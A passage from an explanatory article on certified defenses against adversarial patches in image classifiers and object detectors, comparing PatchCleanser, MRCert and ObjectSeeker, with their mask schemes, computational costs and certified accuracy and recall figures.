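| 3 | 6 | 2,391,495 | 11 hours | 49% |

Xiang and colleagues tested the two-patch version on the same number of images, with two squares that each cover 1% of the image. It certified 45.8% of ImageNet images, compared with 63.2% for one square covering 2%, even though the attacker controls about the same number of pixels in both cases. Certified accuracy was also lower with two patches than with one on CIFAR-10 (76.6% versus 91.2%) and ImageNette (89.2% versus 95.6%).

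The two-patch experiment probably used fewer masks than the standard grid. The published instructions set five masks per side, which gives 25 masks, each 63 pixels wide. The standard six per side gives 36 masks, each 56 pixels wide. Four of the larger masks can hide up to 32% of the image, compared with 25% for four of the smaller ones, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the coarser grid.

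The grid was probably made smaller to save time, since Xiang and colleagues estimate 100 hours for each run. Much of that time goes to testing repeated mask combinations. The script forms all 25 × 25 = 625 ordered pairs of masks and then tests every pair of those pairs, which takes 195,625 predictions per image, although only 15,275 of the combinations are different. Without the repeats, a run would take about 8 hours with 25 masks and about 34 hours with the standard 36.

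Zhou and colleagues explain in *MRCert* that detecting two patches takes two masks at a time, while recovering the label takes four. *MRCert* likewise needs up to four masks to certify a picture that already contains a patch, because the picture differs from the clean one in one region and the certificate has to allow for an attacker who changes a second region. When a picture seems to contain two or more patches, *MRCert* still tries to recover the label but gives no certificate.

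The number of combinations grows so quickly that this approach is practical only for a few patches. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) evaded PatchCleanser by spreading changes over many parts of the image, which a guarantee for one region doesn't cover.

### Masks that don't depend on the patch size

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) uses masks that can remove a patch of unknown size and shape. It protects object detectors, which draw a labeled box around each object in an image. The attacker tries to make the detector miss an object, such as a pedestrian in front of a car.

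ObjectSeeker divides the image with 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones. For each line, it masks everything on one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps the sides. This gives 120 masked images.

A vertical line at pixel c defines two masks, one covering pixels 0 to c − 1 and the other covering pixels c to n − 1. If a patch of width p starts at x, the first mask removes the whole patch when x + p ≤ c, and the second does when x ≥ c. Both fail only when x < c < x + p, which means the line cuts through the patch. To avoid being completely removed by any mask, the patch would have to cross all the lines in both directions, which takes about 94% of the image's width and height.

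The mask also has to leave enough of the object visible. Suppose an image is 1,000 pixels wide, the object spans pixels 400 to 599 and the patch spans pixels 480 to 519. The vertical lines are 33 pixels apart, and the one at 495 cuts through the patch. Masking everything to the right of the line at 462 leaves 62 columns of the object visible, and masking everything to the left of the line at 528 leaves 72. A horizontal line may leave more of the object visible, depending on the patch's height and vertical position.

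This works for object detection because the defense can collect boxes from all the masked images, and one good box from one of them can be enough to reveal the object. The defense discards boxes that mostly repeat what the detector found in the unmasked image and merges the rest.

PatchCleanser can't use the same masks, because two-mask correctness would require the classifier to give the right label with both sides of a line masked, which turns the whole picture grey. The classifier returns the same label for every fully grey picture, so images from at most one class could pass.

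ObjectSeeker's certificate is also weaker than a certificate for a label. In the main experiments, it guarantees only a box with the right label that overlaps the object, even slightly. The detector can still report objects that aren't there.

Xiang and colleagues measured certified recall, the share of real objects for which this guarantee holds. They used VOC, a photo dataset with 20 kinds of object, and a detector configured to find 80% of the objects in clean images. An "over" patch overlaps the object's box, a "far" patch is more than 10% of the image's height and width away from the object, and a "close" patch is anywhere else.

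| Patch location | One square, 1% of the image | Two squares, 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| Close | 46.7% | 24.6% |
| Over | 18.0% | 5.1% |

The 18.0% is the relevant figure if the attacker can put the patch anywhere. It changed little with the patch's shape. With the same masks, certified recall for patches over the object stayed between 16.8% and 21.3% for rectangles with the same area and side ratios of up to 16 to 1. Each figure is for a single shape, so an attacker who could choose among the shapes would reduce the result to 16.8% or less.

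The two-patch figures are less reliable. They come from 200 images, with a smaller set of 40 masks applied in pairs. Xiang and colleagues checked only 1 in 2,500 of the possible pairs of patch locations, so they may have certified objects for which an unchecked pair would have failed, and the true figures could be lower. A full check should have been possible, because the result for a pair of locations depends only on which lines the patches cross.

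### Why a certificate still needs a bound

ObjectSeeker runs without a patch size, but its certification procedure needs one. The procedure goes through every allowed patch and checks whether some mask removes the patch and still gives a good bounding box. Xiang and colleagues point out that nobody can certify a defense against an attacker with unlimited power.

For image classifiers, the limit comes well before the patch fills the image. Suppose the attacker may overwrite either the left half or the right half. Replacing the left half of a dog photograph with the left half of a cat photograph produces an image with half a cat on the left and half a dog on the right. Replacing the right half of the cat photograph with the right half of the dog photograph produces the same image. As in the two-pixel example, any label for this image is wrong for one of the originals, so they can't both have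 a recovery certificate. This holds for any two pictures with different labels, whatever masks or classifier the defender uses.

Larger patches can also weaken defenses without certificates. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested a defense for object detectors that doesn't assume a patch size, and the defense's accuracy dropped quickly as patches designed to defeat it grew. *MRCert*, a newer certified defense for classifiers, still assumes a fixed bound on the patch.
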